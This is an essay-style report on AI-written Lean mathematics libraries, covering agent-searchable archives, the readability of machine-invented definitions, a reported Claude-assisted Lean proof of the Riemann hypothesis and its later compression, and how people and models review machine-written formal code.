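Perhaps design quality matters only because people have limited time and memory. An AI agent can search millions of lemmas and use one even if its name is ugly, so an archive built for agents might work even with bad definitions. Ilin and Nugent accept that code like their agent's could be useful in a repository that agents search, though not in Mathlib.

Kim Morrison and Johan Commelin have proposed a very permissive version of this idea, an archive called merely-true. According to its README, which thequantummilkman quotes in full in *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, approved accounts could add any Lean code that compiles without `sorry` or new axioms, without review. If a new version of Lean broke a file, the maintainers would delete the file and hope that some agent restored it.

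*Lean Pool* (Ilin, 2026) describes an existing archive that is more selective. The archive has 211 completed projects and 3.2 million lines, written by people, AI systems or both, and users can search it by meaning. In an audit of solutions to research-level formalization tasks, more solutions contained declarations matching Lean Pool's than those of any other repository, not counting ordinary imports such as Mathlib. Agents do much of the archive's upkeep. When it moved to Lean 4.34.0, 97 of 191 projects stopped compiling. The first round of repair jobs succeeded for 95 of them, although the combined archive needed more work afterwards.

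*Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* describes another example, an agent-built library based on a numerical analysis textbook. The agents search the library before writing anything new, and other declarations in the library use 74.9% of its 47,890 public declarations. This percentage is weaker evidence than it seems, because a chain of lemmas in which each is used only to prove the next would score just as well.

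So agents can use a large and untidy archive. But this is mostly evidence about theorems, and a theorem can be easy to reuse even if the definitions behind its proof are bad. For instance, Ilin records that one of his later projects uses the archive's version of Grothendieck's vanishing theorem, apparently the one from the study with Nugent. Its statement uses only Mathlib's terms, so a project can cite it without dealing with the 61 poor definitions.

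The ReuseBench results are evidence against the view that agents can put up with bad definitions. The agent in that test had all the earlier code available, but it still needed workarounds for 60% of the definition sets written from textbook text. Agents can write wrappers, but the next agent then has to choose between the definition and the wrapper. If 20 projects define the same concept in their own way, comparing every pair directly takes 190 proofs. Comparing each one with a common version takes only 20, but somebody has to design the common version.

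A workaround can also be unfaithful, which is worse than being wasteful. As with the `Prim` version of Goldbach's conjecture, the next agent will find the mismatch if it states its goal using Mathlib's definitions, but not if it uses the archive's.

An archive can also consolidate its definitions after papers have been formalized. *Paper2Lean* (2026) describes a system that formalizes a batch of research papers and then has an agent group the definitions that express the same concept. The system merges those that recur most often into a shared interface and rebuilds the affected projects. This means redoing some work, but by then it is clear which concepts several papers need, information that isn't available during the first proof. By contrast, the AI-written library Tau Ceti is intended to be reusable and general from the start, according to Reservoir.

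In a February 2026 discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive, Commelin argued that AI systems by their nature produce code that looks useful and polished, so its quality has to be tested through heavy use outside Mathlib. An archive for agents would be a good place for this. It could keep every theorem Lean accepts, while Mathlib would consider only definitions that several other projects had built on without workarounds.

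## How far people can follow a proof written in machine-made terms

Agents can build on a definition that no person has understood. Whether this is a problem for people depends on what they want from the proof. They may want to confirm that the theorem proved is the one named in the title, to check a particular step, or to understand why the theorem is true. Each aim requires them to understand a different amount of the machine-made vocabulary.

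### What a reader has to know

To confirm the statement, a reader needs to understand only the terms it depends on. If the prover invented none of those terms, the reader could confirm the statement even if every name inside the proof were as meaningless as `fn_42`.

Checking a step takes more. Consider this line from the earlier proof that the sum of three Zib numbers is Zib:

```lean
have hab : Zib (a + b) := zib_add ha hb
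```

To check the step, a reader has to look up what Zib means and what `zib_add` states, but can skip the proof of `zib_add`. In a deep library, looking up one definition may lead to dozens of others. The work is still mechanical, and it doesn't depend on the names, so the step would be just as easy to check if Zib were called Q17.

People rarely follow a step to find out whether it is valid, since the kernel has already accepted it. They may want to see where the proof uses a certain hypothesis, whether the step would work in a different theorem, or whether the "primes" in it are really primes. Software can do much of the looking up. Naskręcki (2026) offers a browser tool for machine-checked proofs in arithmetic that lets readers trace every dependency and switch between exact formulas and the shorter defined notation.

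Understanding is harder to define, but people who understand a proof can usually tell you which steps matter most, why anyone would try them, and what goes wrong without a certain hypothesis. For `zib_add`, one sentence is enough: if two piles each split into equal halves, then combining the halves splits the joint pile equally. That sentence is not written anywhere in the Lean code. Nobody can remember every step of a thousand-page proof, so people remember a few concepts and the main facts about each. The choice of definitions matters a great deal because it determines what those concepts are. Unfolding a definition helps with a single step, but unfolding all of them would remove the concepts a reader needs to remember the proof.

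### Names that suggest too much

Suppose an AI system writes this definition:

```lean
def IsDistance (d : Nat → Nat → Nat) : Prop :=
  (∀ x, d x x = 0) ∧ (∀ x y, d x y = d y x)
```

The definition `IsDistance` has two conditions: every number is at distance 0 from itself, and the distance from x to y equals the distance from y to x. Mathematicians also expect that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The square of the difference between two numbers satisfies `IsDistance` but breaks this rule. Under it, 0 and 2 are 4 apart, while going from 0 to 1 and then from 1 to 2 adds up to only 2.

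Suppose a lemma inside a proof concludes that a function d satisfies `IsDistance`. The lemma is true, and the kernel rejects any later step that uses the rule about detours without a separate proof of it, so the name cannot make the final theorem false. Someone who checks the step will look up the definition and notice that it omits this rule. But someone who skims the proof for its main idea will think that it constructs a distance, and may explain the rest of the argument by a property that d doesn't have.

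Misleading names are therefore most harmful to understanding, since a reader following a long argument can't keep looking everything up. A name can also hide something the reader already knows. An expert could read the long-named duplicate of `sheafSections` in the Grothendieck project without recognising it.

### Evidence from programs

The closest experiments concern programs. In LILO, Grand and colleagues give a language model each function's code and some examples of its use, and the model writes a short description and a name to replace Stitch's label, such as `fn_42`. In a text-editing domain, Stitch had stored the pattern "a or e or i or o or u", which the model named `vowel_regex`. The model names functions in sequence, so later names can build on earlier ones. A function whose code contained `not vowel_regex` became `replace_consonant_with_substring`.

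Grand and colleagues then measured how the names affected a language model that writes new programs. The table shows the average share of test tasks it solved over three runs.

| | Text editing | Reasoning about scenes | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No library | 76.1% | 88.7% | 32.1% |
| Library with labels like `fn_42` | 53.2% | 85.8% | 21.0% |
| Library with names and descriptions | 62.9% | 88.0% | 21.0% |

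The library with bare labels made the model worse in every domain. Using names instead recovered a little under half of the loss in text editing, most of the small loss in scene reasoning, and none of it in drawing. The results varied a lot between runs, especially in drawing, so the effect is reasonably clear only in text editing. The models are also old, and current ones may handle bare labels better. Still, it seems that meaningless names can confuse a language model much as they can confuse a person.

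Some of the names and descriptions were poor. The model named two polygon-drawing functions after their inner workings, a loop of moves and turns, instead of the shapes they draw. It also tended to repeat itself. It correctly described one function as increasing an angle at each step. It then used the same idea for a second function, where it was unclear which angle it meant, and described a third as doubling a length that stays constant. An early description can thus make later ones worse, and a reader who sees the same idea three times may take the repetition as confirmation.

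Grand and colleagues present the names as an aid to human readers too, but their experiments measure only the effect on machines. In 2024, TroVE's developers reported that people judged whether solutions were correct 31% faster and 13% more accurately with TroVE's solutions than with those of baseline systems. This compares whole systems, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the learned functions. TroVE's solutions were also simpler in general, and the later re-examination found that it hardly reused its functions on competition mathematics.

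The gain in speed probably carries over to proofs, at least for someone checking a single step, because a shorter text with sensible names takes less time to read. The gain in accuracy is harder to transfer, since the kernel already decides whether a proof is valid. The closest task for a person is judging whether a definition is faithful, and neither study tested anything like that. Programs are also easier to follow than proofs. Anyone who doubts the description of a drawing function can run it and look at the picture, but most definitions in advanced mathematics can't be tried out this way. TroVE's solutions call one or two functions, while a theorem in Mathlib can rest on 300 layers of definitions and lemmas.

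### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The 1859 hypothesis concerns the zeta function. This function is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + ⋯ when the real part of s is above 1, and it extends to every complex number except 1. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. This is equivalent to saying that the standard estimate for the number of primes up to X is never off by much more than √X.

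Alpöge published a four-page note and the Lean code, but no paper. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that the code has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. Only one of those files contained any comments, according to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*. Alpöge had also mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages, but later said this was a joke. He wrote that "the Lean is full of garbage obviously, but compiles," according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*.

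The statement, by contrast, is short and comes from Mathlib:

```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1), s.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. The zeta function has no value at 1, but functions in Lean need a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns it an arbitrary value there. The condition that s is not 1 keeps that value from affecting the Riemann hypothesis. The `1 / 2` is a real number here, so Lean does not round it down to 0.

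A reader can check that Mathlib's `riemannZeta` is the Riemann zeta function without unfolding its definition. The definition doesn't use the familiar sum of 1/n^s, because Mathlib constructs the function in a different way. But Mathlib has proofs that the function equals this sum wherever the real part of s is above 1, and that it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. Together, these properties determine the function everywhere except at 1.

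*Formalizing Zeta and L-Functions in Lean* (2025) mentions another Lean statement of the Riemann hypothesis, by Gomes and Kontorovich, based on the alternating sum 1 − 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ − ⋯. This sum converges whenever the real part of s is above 0, and it equals (1 − 2¹⁻ˢ) times the zeta function. The paper suggests formalizing a proof that the two versions are equivalent, which would be another good test of Mathlib's statement.

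### One day of checking

On November 21, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the statement and proof of Alpöge's theorem. The Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed their announcement. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem matched Mathlib's statement. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the communities checked the proof by running several checkers on an inert export, a file that contains the finished proof but none of the source code, so malicious code in the Lean files could not interfere. Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof.

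Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, kept a public log of his own checks. He compiled all 175,187 files without errors and confirmed that the five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. They include the Riemann hypothesis and a generalized version for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function used to study primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. The checker nanoda accepted the proof in about 28 minutes, and con-leche did so in just over three. A third checker, lean4lean, at first reached its limit on computing steps in five files, but these passed after Sutherland raised the limit.

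ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that an independent rebuild, on a machine with no network connection, exactly reproduced all 61.5 billion bytes of the exported proof. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

Sutherland also checked the statement by testing whether Alpöge's theorem could be used to prove other statements equivalent to the hypothesis. A secretly weakened version could not be used to prove them.

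The most famous open problem in mathematics went from announcement to certification in a day, without anyone needing to know any of the invented definitions. At that point, however, not even Alpöge could follow the whole argument. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* quotes a footnote in which he concedes that his own summary of the parts Claude worked out "might make zero sense".

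### From 17 million lines to 76,000

A volunteer project called rh-trim tried to make the proof more readable by removing whatever it didn't need. The volunteers mapped the code and found that the final argument makes up only 6.6% of it, which is more than a million lines if that is a share of the lines. The rest builds the tools that the argument requires, including whole mathematical theories that Mathlib lacks. When the volunteers used automatic tools to delete everything the main theorems did not depend on, the code shrank by at most about 8%, and they never got the reduced version to compile.

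Deletion achieves so little because a proof can depend on something even when its theorem can easily be proved without it. The first proof of the small theorem `three_doubles` has no unused parts, so a tool that looks for unused code would leave it unchanged, yet the unfolded version needed neither Zib nor `zib_add`.

On November 25, Luke Sernau of Anthropic published a much shorter proof that he and several colleagues had produced with Claude. He has only outlined the method, in remarks that ITHome reproduces. The team unfolded the definitions to get a long, flat proof, looked for ways to simplify it, and then repackaged the result as new definitions and lemmas. Flattening the proof let them simplify across file boundaries, where the volunteers' tools had got stuck. Unfolding everything at once would be impossible in a library this deep, so they presumably worked in pieces.

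This resembles earlier compression programs, which also looked for a better set of definitions for an existing proof, but Sernau's team changed the mathematics as well. For example, they replaced everything connected with Vandiver's conjecture, an old problem in number theory, with a completely different argument.

They published two versions. The table gives approximate sizes, and the smaller count leaves out comments and blank lines.

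| | Lines of code | All lines | Files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15 million | 17.4 million | 175,187 |
| Readable version | 300,000 | 477,000 | 801 |
| Compact version | 76,000 | 113,000 | 792 |

The compact version is about 200 times shorter than the original. It takes one or two hours to build on an ordinary 12-core computer that already has Mathlib, while the original took 21 hours on a powerful rented machine. Both new versions prove the same five theorems from the same three axioms. They passed a replay through Lean's kernel, a comparison of the statements using Comparator, and several independent checkers. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Rubinstein finished his check of the compact version on November 26.

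The readable version has four times as much code as the compact one, along with extensive explanations and a navigation guide. The team that had worked hardest to shorten the proof therefore did not think the shortest version was the easiest to read. Claude wrote both the code and the explanations, so the warning from LILO applies, and someone needs to check the explanations against the definitions they describe. When the new versions came out, no mathematician had read either one in full.

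The rewrite does show that the proof could be written in a different vocabulary. A mathematician who had spent those five days learning the original definitions would have learned much that the theorem doesn't need, including the material around Vandiver's conjecture. Others were working on their own versions. One developer commented that he had rewritten about 70% of the proof in 35,000 lines, using GPT-6.2 Sol on a $100 subscription, when Anthropic finished first.

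The line counts don't separate the saving due to better definitions from the saving due to better arguments. Listing the definitions that appear in both the original and the compact version would be a good start.

### Explaining the argument to people

Alpöge's note gives some idea of how the proof works. The proof builds on an argument by Stepanov for a relative of the Riemann hypothesis that concerns equations over finite number systems. To limit the number of solutions of an equation, Stepanov constructed a polynomial that has a zero of high multiplicity at every solution. (For instance, (x − 1)³ has a zero of multiplicity 3 at x = 1.) A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counted with multiplicity, so if every solution is a zero of multiplicity at least m, there are at most D/m solutions.

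Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to multiplicity. Alpöge, quoted by thezvi in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, compares the problem to differentiating whole numbers. The solution was to chain together many theta lifts, operations from the theory of automorphic forms, each of which mimics multiplicity. For a weighted count of the primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of length √X. Alpöge expected this one line to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

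A specialist probably learns more about the proof from that line than from any hundred thousand lines of the original code, where almost no comments identified the important step.

Rubinstein has gone further and explained the core argument in 15 steps. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes one of the central ideas, which is to construct objects whose high divisibility conflicts with a limit on their size. In the simplest example, a whole number divisible by 2¹⁰⁰ is either zero or at least 2¹⁰⁰ in size, so if we can show that it is smaller, it must be zero. Divisibility seems to play the same role here as multiplicity does in Stepanov's argument.

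Three longer accounts existed by the end of November:

- Rubinstein's own exposition, in a version dated November 22, has 265 pages. Several intermediate results still lack a proof that people can readily follow. He wrote it with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini.
- The project rh-lean-roadmap published an account of 1,687 pages.
- Naskręcki prepared one of 1,155 pages.

AI systems did much of the work on the two longest accounts, and no one had independently reviewed either in full. According to HeadTopics' *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している*, Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London had predicted that mathematicians working together could produce a readable version of under 10,000 pages, and perhaps under 1,000. That length now looks achievable, but understanding the proof is taking longer. In December, IBTimes Australia still reported Oxford's James Maynard as saying that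 no human fully understood the proof.

A readable account also brings back the risk of error that the formal proof removed. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 mathematical manuscripts it released in October because of a sign error in one of them. Only about 42% of the main results in the remaining manuscripts had a formal proof in Lean. Even a correct account may explain a different proof from the one Lean checked. A preprint on OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result argued that the Lean proof did not correspond to the argument in the accompanying paper. If so, anyone who studied the paper learned an argument that Lean had never checked. The new accounts of Alpöge's proof can reduce this risk by linking each step to the Lean lemma it explains, but somebody still has to read the invented definitions to confirm that the two match.

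### Truth and understanding

Mathematicians disagree about how much this matters. On one view, once a theorem's statement is clean, the vocabulary in its proof doesn't affect whether to believe it. The Riemann case supports this view about as well as any single case could. Maynard was 98 or 99% certain that the proof was correct, and Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called it "exceedingly likely to be correct" while adding that no human understood it yet. The rewrite is even better evidence, because Sernau's team replaced nearly all of the text and all five theorems remained unchanged.

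Reading would not be a safer method for a proof of this size either. The Indian Express reports that referees at a leading journal spent years reviewing Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, but could not certify it as a whole. Hales then turned to proof assistants, and the formal version took about 20 years of human labour.

The critics of Alpöge's release mostly accept that the theorem is true, but they think a proof should do more than establish a fact. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to publish a proof without fully understanding it. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* quotes Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University, who objects that mathematics is about the question "why?" and that the proof doesn't answer it at all. The *Leiden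 Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* likewise says that proofs are valuable for the understanding they impart as well as for their certainty.

Terence Tao had made a more specific version of this argument before the proof existed. In a March 2026 interview that Understanding AI quotes, he said that mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a solution to require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. In a lecture on October 9, he compared open problems to lighthouses, which guide exploration but are not the destination. He argued that failed attempts and partial progress can be worth more than the solution, and that automated tools that arrive too quickly may cut the exploration short. According to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, he later said of Alpöge and Claude's work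 that "we've learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did", and compared it to strip-mining a landscape and leaving it barren.

The description of a barren landscape seems fair for 17 million lines without comments, but as a prediction it already looks too gloomy. Within ten days of the release, mathematicians had an outline of the argument and a proof more than a hundred times shorter, and Axiom had announced an extension to a wider class of zeta functions. The extension assumes three results from the literature as axioms, and people still need to check that these match the published theorems.

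Tao's worry about exploration has more support. AI systems did most of the simplifying and much of the explaining, and they finished before the people who were trying to do it themselves. Alessandro Maria Masullo had written about 940 pages on a different approach without AI, but had not finished the manuscript when Alpöge made his announcement. If Masullo's proof works, mathematicians will have a second explanation in terms that a person chose. But anyone starting such a project now has much less reason to spend years on it.

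We also can't tell yet whether the proof contains the kind of new mathematics that Tao hoped for. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, Jonathan Keating of Oxford says that an earlier AI proof of a weaker result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, used many ideas that people had already toyed with but never put together. Counting the new names in Alpöge's code would not settle the question, because an unfamiliar name may stand for a familiar concept, as `Zib` does for `Even`.

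Readers would learn more from comparing several versions of the proof than from studying one. If a concept disappears when someone rewrites the proof, like the material around Vandiver's conjecture, it was only one way to reach the result. Concepts that appear in every short version, whether a person or a machine wrote it, are probably necessary to the argument, and people who want to understand the Riemann hypothesis should learn them first.

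## Who reviews machine-written libraries, and what they read

AI systems can write definitions much faster than people can read them. The maintainers of any library that accepts machine-written code therefore have to decide what a person must read, what a model can review, and what can go unread once the kernel has accepted it. *Formalizing inverse problems in the age of AI* (Clason, Helin and colleagues, 2026) places Mathlib and Tau Ceti at opposite ends of a range. People review everything in Mathlib, and AI agents review all the mathematics in Tau Ceti. The paper's own library, AutoIP, lies in between. It covers inverse problems, which involve inferring causes from measurements, such as an image from scanner data. People check that each formal statement in AutoIP matches the intended one, but nobody reads the proofs.

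The kernel checks everything in all five of these libraries. The last column shows what nobody else looks at.

| Library | People read | Models read | Only the kernel reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | definitions, statements, proofs | not part of the decision | nothing |
| Tau Ceti | roadmaps and review rubrics | definitions, statements, proofs | nothing |
| Lean Pool | questions that the model's review raises | definitions, statements, sources, code quality | details of the proofs |
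| AutoIP | definitions, statements | definitions, statements | proofs |
| EconCSLib | a paper's definitions and statements | the same | proofs, and probably much of the shared library |

### The queue at Mathlib

The best argument for human review is the quality of Mathlib's definitions. Gusakov, Nelson and Watt (2025), in *Structuring Definitions in Mathematical Libraries*, note that contributors often settle on a definition only after long trial and error, and that a definition in the library is usually good. Other projects rely on that quality. *Banach lattices and phase retrieval* (2026), a case study of AI-assisted formalization, gives Mathlib's careful design as the main reason to trust its results. The team also built its library at a pace that let people understand it.

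Human review is slow. *MathlibPR* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2026) cites a backlog of about 300 contributions and a median wait of around two weeks. That is tolerable for a single contribution, but a new theory usually takes a long series of them, each building on the last. Liu and colleagues sent Mathlib only six of their machine-made lemmas, partly because a bulk submission would have overloaded the volunteers. Buzzard needed many facts about elliptic curves for his Fermat project, and progress was slow. In *sloplib* (2026), he asked what exactly was wrong with letting AI write the code. He expected the proofs to be about ten times too long, but he would at least have had them.

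### Model reviewers in Tau Ceti and Lean Pool

In Tau Ceti, people write roadmaps, which are plans for formalizing an area of mathematics, and other people review them. AI agents write the Lean code, and other agents review it using rubrics that people wrote. According to the project's README, the rubrics cover scope, correctness, reuse, attribution, interface design, generality, placement, naming, documentation, proof quality and deprecation. The rubrics include instructions to look for statements that are vacuous or mean the wrong thing, and for work that only moves a difficulty somewhere else. The reviewing agent approves the work, requests changes or blocks it. The project's system for starting reviews automatically is switched off for now, so people start them from the command line.

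This arrangement lets experts concentrate on what the library should contain instead of reading millions of lines. The project expects trust in its definitions to grow as later work builds on them. Popov and Rastelli (2026) give an example in *Vertex Operator Algebras in Lean*. Their library constructs the moonshine module, an algebraic object whose symmetries are known to form the Monster, the largest sporadic group. They proved that these symmetries match the group that Axiom's classification of finite simple groups uses as the Monster. This is good evidence that Axiom correctly defined the Monster, one of the 26 sporadic groups.

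Until such evidence exists, anyone who needs to trust a definition still has to read it, even if a model has already reviewed it. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) considers using Tau Ceti's definitions to state more theorems, but warns that each one would need careful review.

Lean Pool accepts finished projects from many authors. Ilin explains that a project must have no `sorry` and no axioms beyond the standard three. It also needs a card that lists its authors and sources and describes its main results in ordinary language. A model then checks whether the Lean statements match the advertised results and reviews the project's novelty, significance, sources and code quality. It has found mismatched statements, incomplete results and duplicate definitions.

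Most of the reports approved the project. When a report from the model recommended changes, the maintainers closed some contributions and eventually merged others, but nobody independently checked how often the model was right. The median cost per report was 20 cents for 285 earlier reports and $89 at list prices for six reports from a newer version of the service, which the project later paused. Ilin wrote one page of the paper himself, and AI produced almost all the rest, including this account of the reviews.

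### Reading only the statements

AutoIP's authors wrote its definitions and theorems in an ordinary mathematical document. Each has its own Lean file, which contains its formal statement and no others. A reviewer reads the document and the Lean file side by side, and needs to be able to read Lean but not to write it. The library has 22,312 lines of code. By November 2026, AI agents had reviewed everything, and the authors had reviewed all 22 definitions that construct new objects and 25 of the 51 theorems that AutoIP itself states in Lean.

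Even a short statement can mislead a careful reader who doesn't know Mathlib's conventions. Mathlib's `Module.finrank` gives the dimension of a space as a natural number and is set to 0, by convention, for every infinite-dimensional space. One of AutoIP's lemmas was meant to state that if U is finite-dimensional and has a smaller dimension than V, then V contains a nonzero vector at right angles to all of U. The first Lean version compared the dimensions with `finrank`. If V is infinite-dimensional, its `finrank` is 0, and no natural number is smaller than 0, so the lemma did not apply to infinite-dimensional V, which the original covered.

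Clason and colleagues also test the statements mechanically. For each statement, a program sets AI agents two tasks, which are to find a case where the hypotheses hold and one where they fail, with proofs for both. These tests revealed that a theorem in a standard textbook has a hypothesis that is almost impossible to satisfy. An agent had first passed the test with a space whose only point is 0, and the problem emerged only when the tests required nontrivial examples. The `finrank` lemma would have passed, since its hypotheses hold whenever V is finite-dimensional and larger than U.

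Popov and Rastelli's 2,807-page companion book prints each Lean theorem next to the textbook version, with an explanation of its conventions and hypotheses and a note on whether the Lean version is equivalent, stronger or weaker. Each chapter has two referees, one for clarity and one for fidelity. Even so, after a report from an outside reviewer, Popov and Rastelli flagged 97 declarations, none of them a main result, as vacuous because their hypotheses mention a type that has no elements.

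EconCSLib is meant to make this kind of checking practical for researchers who formalize their own papers. Garg provides a dashboard where a person compares each statement in the paper with its Lean translation and records the result. A model judge checks that every statement has a Lean counterpart and that the translations are accurate, then audits the whole formalization. A separate report lists added assumptions and places where the Lean proof departs from the paper.

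People don't check the shared library, so if a paper's definition uses another definition from that library, the short file they read doesn't include every definition the paper's statements depend on. Garg also acknowledges that checking translations requires people who know Lean, although the workflow is meant for researchers who don't.

Other tools select what to read from the whole vocabulary. *LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) mentions a theorem about Brownian motion with 227 declarations in its dependency graph. A tool called Lean Compass picks out 14 of them for a person to check.

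A reviewer who reads only the statements skips most design questions. Ilin and Nugent point out that a proof can pass the kernel and still leave later users with duplicated definitions or awkward conversions between types.

AutoIP had a similar problem with the Moore–Penrose inverse, which extends the inverse to operators that don't have one. It should be a linear map defined on part of a space, but the agent defined it as a function on the whole space that returned 0 wherever the inverse has no value, and proved linearity separately. Every later use then needed an extra hypothesis and another proof of the same facts. An AI reviewer had accepted this definition, and the repair took several hours of agent computing time. The agents now have to explain why they chose each construction, and an author approves or rejects the choice without having to read proofs.

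### When a reviewed definition changes

A review applies only as long as the definitions beneath the statement stay the same. Take the earlier chain of definitions behind the fake Goldbach theorem, this time with `Divs` defined correctly, and add the separate lemma about Zib numbers:

```text
Divs  →  Triv  →  Prim  →  goldbach
Zib   →  zib_add
```

Suppose a person has approved all six items, and an agent then changes `n = d * k` to `n = d * d` in `Divs`. This also changes the meaning of `Triv`, `Prim` and the Goldbach statement, though their text stays the same, so the person has to review all four items again. The two Zib items are unaffected.

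A program can keep track of this with hashes, which work as fingerprints of the text. The fingerprint of each item also includes those of the definitions it uses:

```text
F(Divs)     = hash(text of Divs)
F(Triv)     = hash(text of Triv, F(Divs))
F(Prim)     = hash(text of Prim, F(Triv))
F(goldbach) = hash(statement of goldbach, F(Prim), F(Even))
```

A change to `Divs` changes all four fingerprints, so all four approvals expire. The fingerprints don't cover proofs, so agents can rewrite those without affecting any approvals. But a fingerprint can't show whether the meaning has changed. If the agent had written the equivalent `n = k * d`, the same four approvals would have expired. A short proof that the old and new versions of `Divs` agree would settle all four reviews.

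AutoIP's records use this method for both the Lean statements and the ordinary mathematical text. Clason and colleagues reorganised the library several times, and they say the records made this practical by showing exactly which statements they had to read again.

Li and Zhang (2026), in *GenLimitLib*, combine fingerprints with three levels of human audit. Their library covers 30 papers on how a program can learn to generate new valid strings from examples. It has 124,275 lines of Lean and lists 405 claims from the papers, not all of them formalized. Each level of audit includes the one before:

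- At level 1, a person checks that the assumptions, inputs, outputs and conclusion of each theorem match the paper.
- At level 2, the person also checks that the Lean version of an algorithm is the algorithm in the paper.
- At level 3, the person also compares the intermediate lemmas and the structure of the proof.

Each audit stores fingerprints of the declarations it covers, so a change to an intermediate lemma can reopen a level 3 audit without affecting a level 1 audit.

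AutoIP shows what a level 3 audit could add. The lecture notes it follows use the flawed textbook theorem to prove that several methods converge. The Lean proofs reached the same correct conclusions with a different argument, so nobody had to notice that the original one failed, and comparing only the statements would not have revealed it.

### How well models review

Qiu and colleagues tested whether models can tell if a Lean statement matches its source. They collected 197 cases from 18 projects. Each statement relied on its project's own definitions, and 110 of the statements did not match their source. The best of six models, GPT-6.1 Sol, was right 82.7% of the time. Its reported scores imply that it missed 18 of the 110 mismatches, or about one in six, and wrongly rejected 16 of the 87 good statements.

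GPT-6 Astra drafted the labels in the answer key, and a person decided only the cases where its confidence was low. Where Astra gave a wrong label with high confidence, a model that made the same mistake would be scored as correct.

A detailed checklist may help. The prompt in *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) requires a model to match every Lean hypothesis and conclusion with the paper, unfold local definitions, and check that the hypotheses can all be true at once. A model that followed it would probably find that `Prim` means only "at least 1".

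Judging whether code is good enough for Mathlib has been harder. Xie and colleagues collected 15,895 versions of contributions to Mathlib, all of which compiled. Reviewers had accepted 11,409, and the other 4,486 were later revised or never merged. The researchers tested coding agents that could search the library but not see the reviewers' discussion. On 500 versions of each kind, Codex with GPT-5.4 approved 92% of the accepted ones but identified only 12% of the others as not ready. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 also identified 12% of the others, and it failed to give a usable answer in 44% of cases, often because it ran out of time.

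A reviewer like Codex would let most unready code through. But some of the unready versions may have needed only small changes, and both models are now old.

*ProofJudge* (Caldwell, 2026) got better results on an easier task. It used 218 declarations from Mathlib contributions, pairing the version reviewers sent back with the version they accepted. A model scored each version separately from 1 to 10 on five points: use of the existing library, use of automation, structure, quality of the statement, and Mathlib's conventions. The model could make up to 20 tool calls to inspect the library. Claude Sonnet 5 scored the accepted version higher 80.8% of the time, at $1.39 per pair. The weakest of the six models did so 63.5% of the time, and two open-weight models reached about 70% at a tenth of the cost.

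In one case, the first version proved a result already in Mathlib, and the accepted version replaced the proof with a one-line citation. Every model scored the first version lower in every run.

This test was easier than the one in *MathlibPR*, both because Caldwell used a model, Claude Sonnet 5 again, to select contributions that had changed significantly during review, and because telling which of two versions is better is easier than deciding whether one version is good enough. The scores were also unstable: repeating a run reversed between a fifth and nearly half of the verdicts. Tau Ceti contributors can run a review privately before posting it, so unless the project guards against it, they could repeat the review until they get an approval. Tau Ceti is building prototypes that use people and models to compare the quality of different reviews.

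AutoIP offers some evidence on whether model reviewers share the writer's blind spots. GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed AutoIP's code using slightly adapted versions of Tau Ceti's rubrics and raised about 300 objections. Claude Opus 5, which had written the code, acted on just over half of them. Claude Opus 5 then reviewed the revised library in a separate session and raised over 450 new objections. So a model can find fault with its own code, but the reviews showed no sign of converging on a finished version.

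Reviews of whether the statements were faithful gave steadier results. Claude Opus 5 flagged 17 of 224 items as mismatches. After the reorganisation gave each item its own file, three rounds of review with Claude Opus 5.5 found only one mismatch in total. The smaller task probably helped, as Clason and colleagues suggest, and the newer model may have helped too. But models from the same family had written the code, so the reviewing models' agreement is weaker evidence than a person's or an unrelated model's would be.

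Simple counts avoid the problem of unstable verdicts. The quality indicators of Kim Morrison and Rémy Degenne combine counts with review by a model. According to Asher and Pellegrino, the model checks Mathlib, Tau Ceti, FormalFrontier and other libraries for unnecessary hypotheses and duplicated material, one declaration or file at a time. A program counts, for example, how often code outside a definition's file unfolds the definition. Frequent unfolding suggests that the definition lacks basic lemmas.

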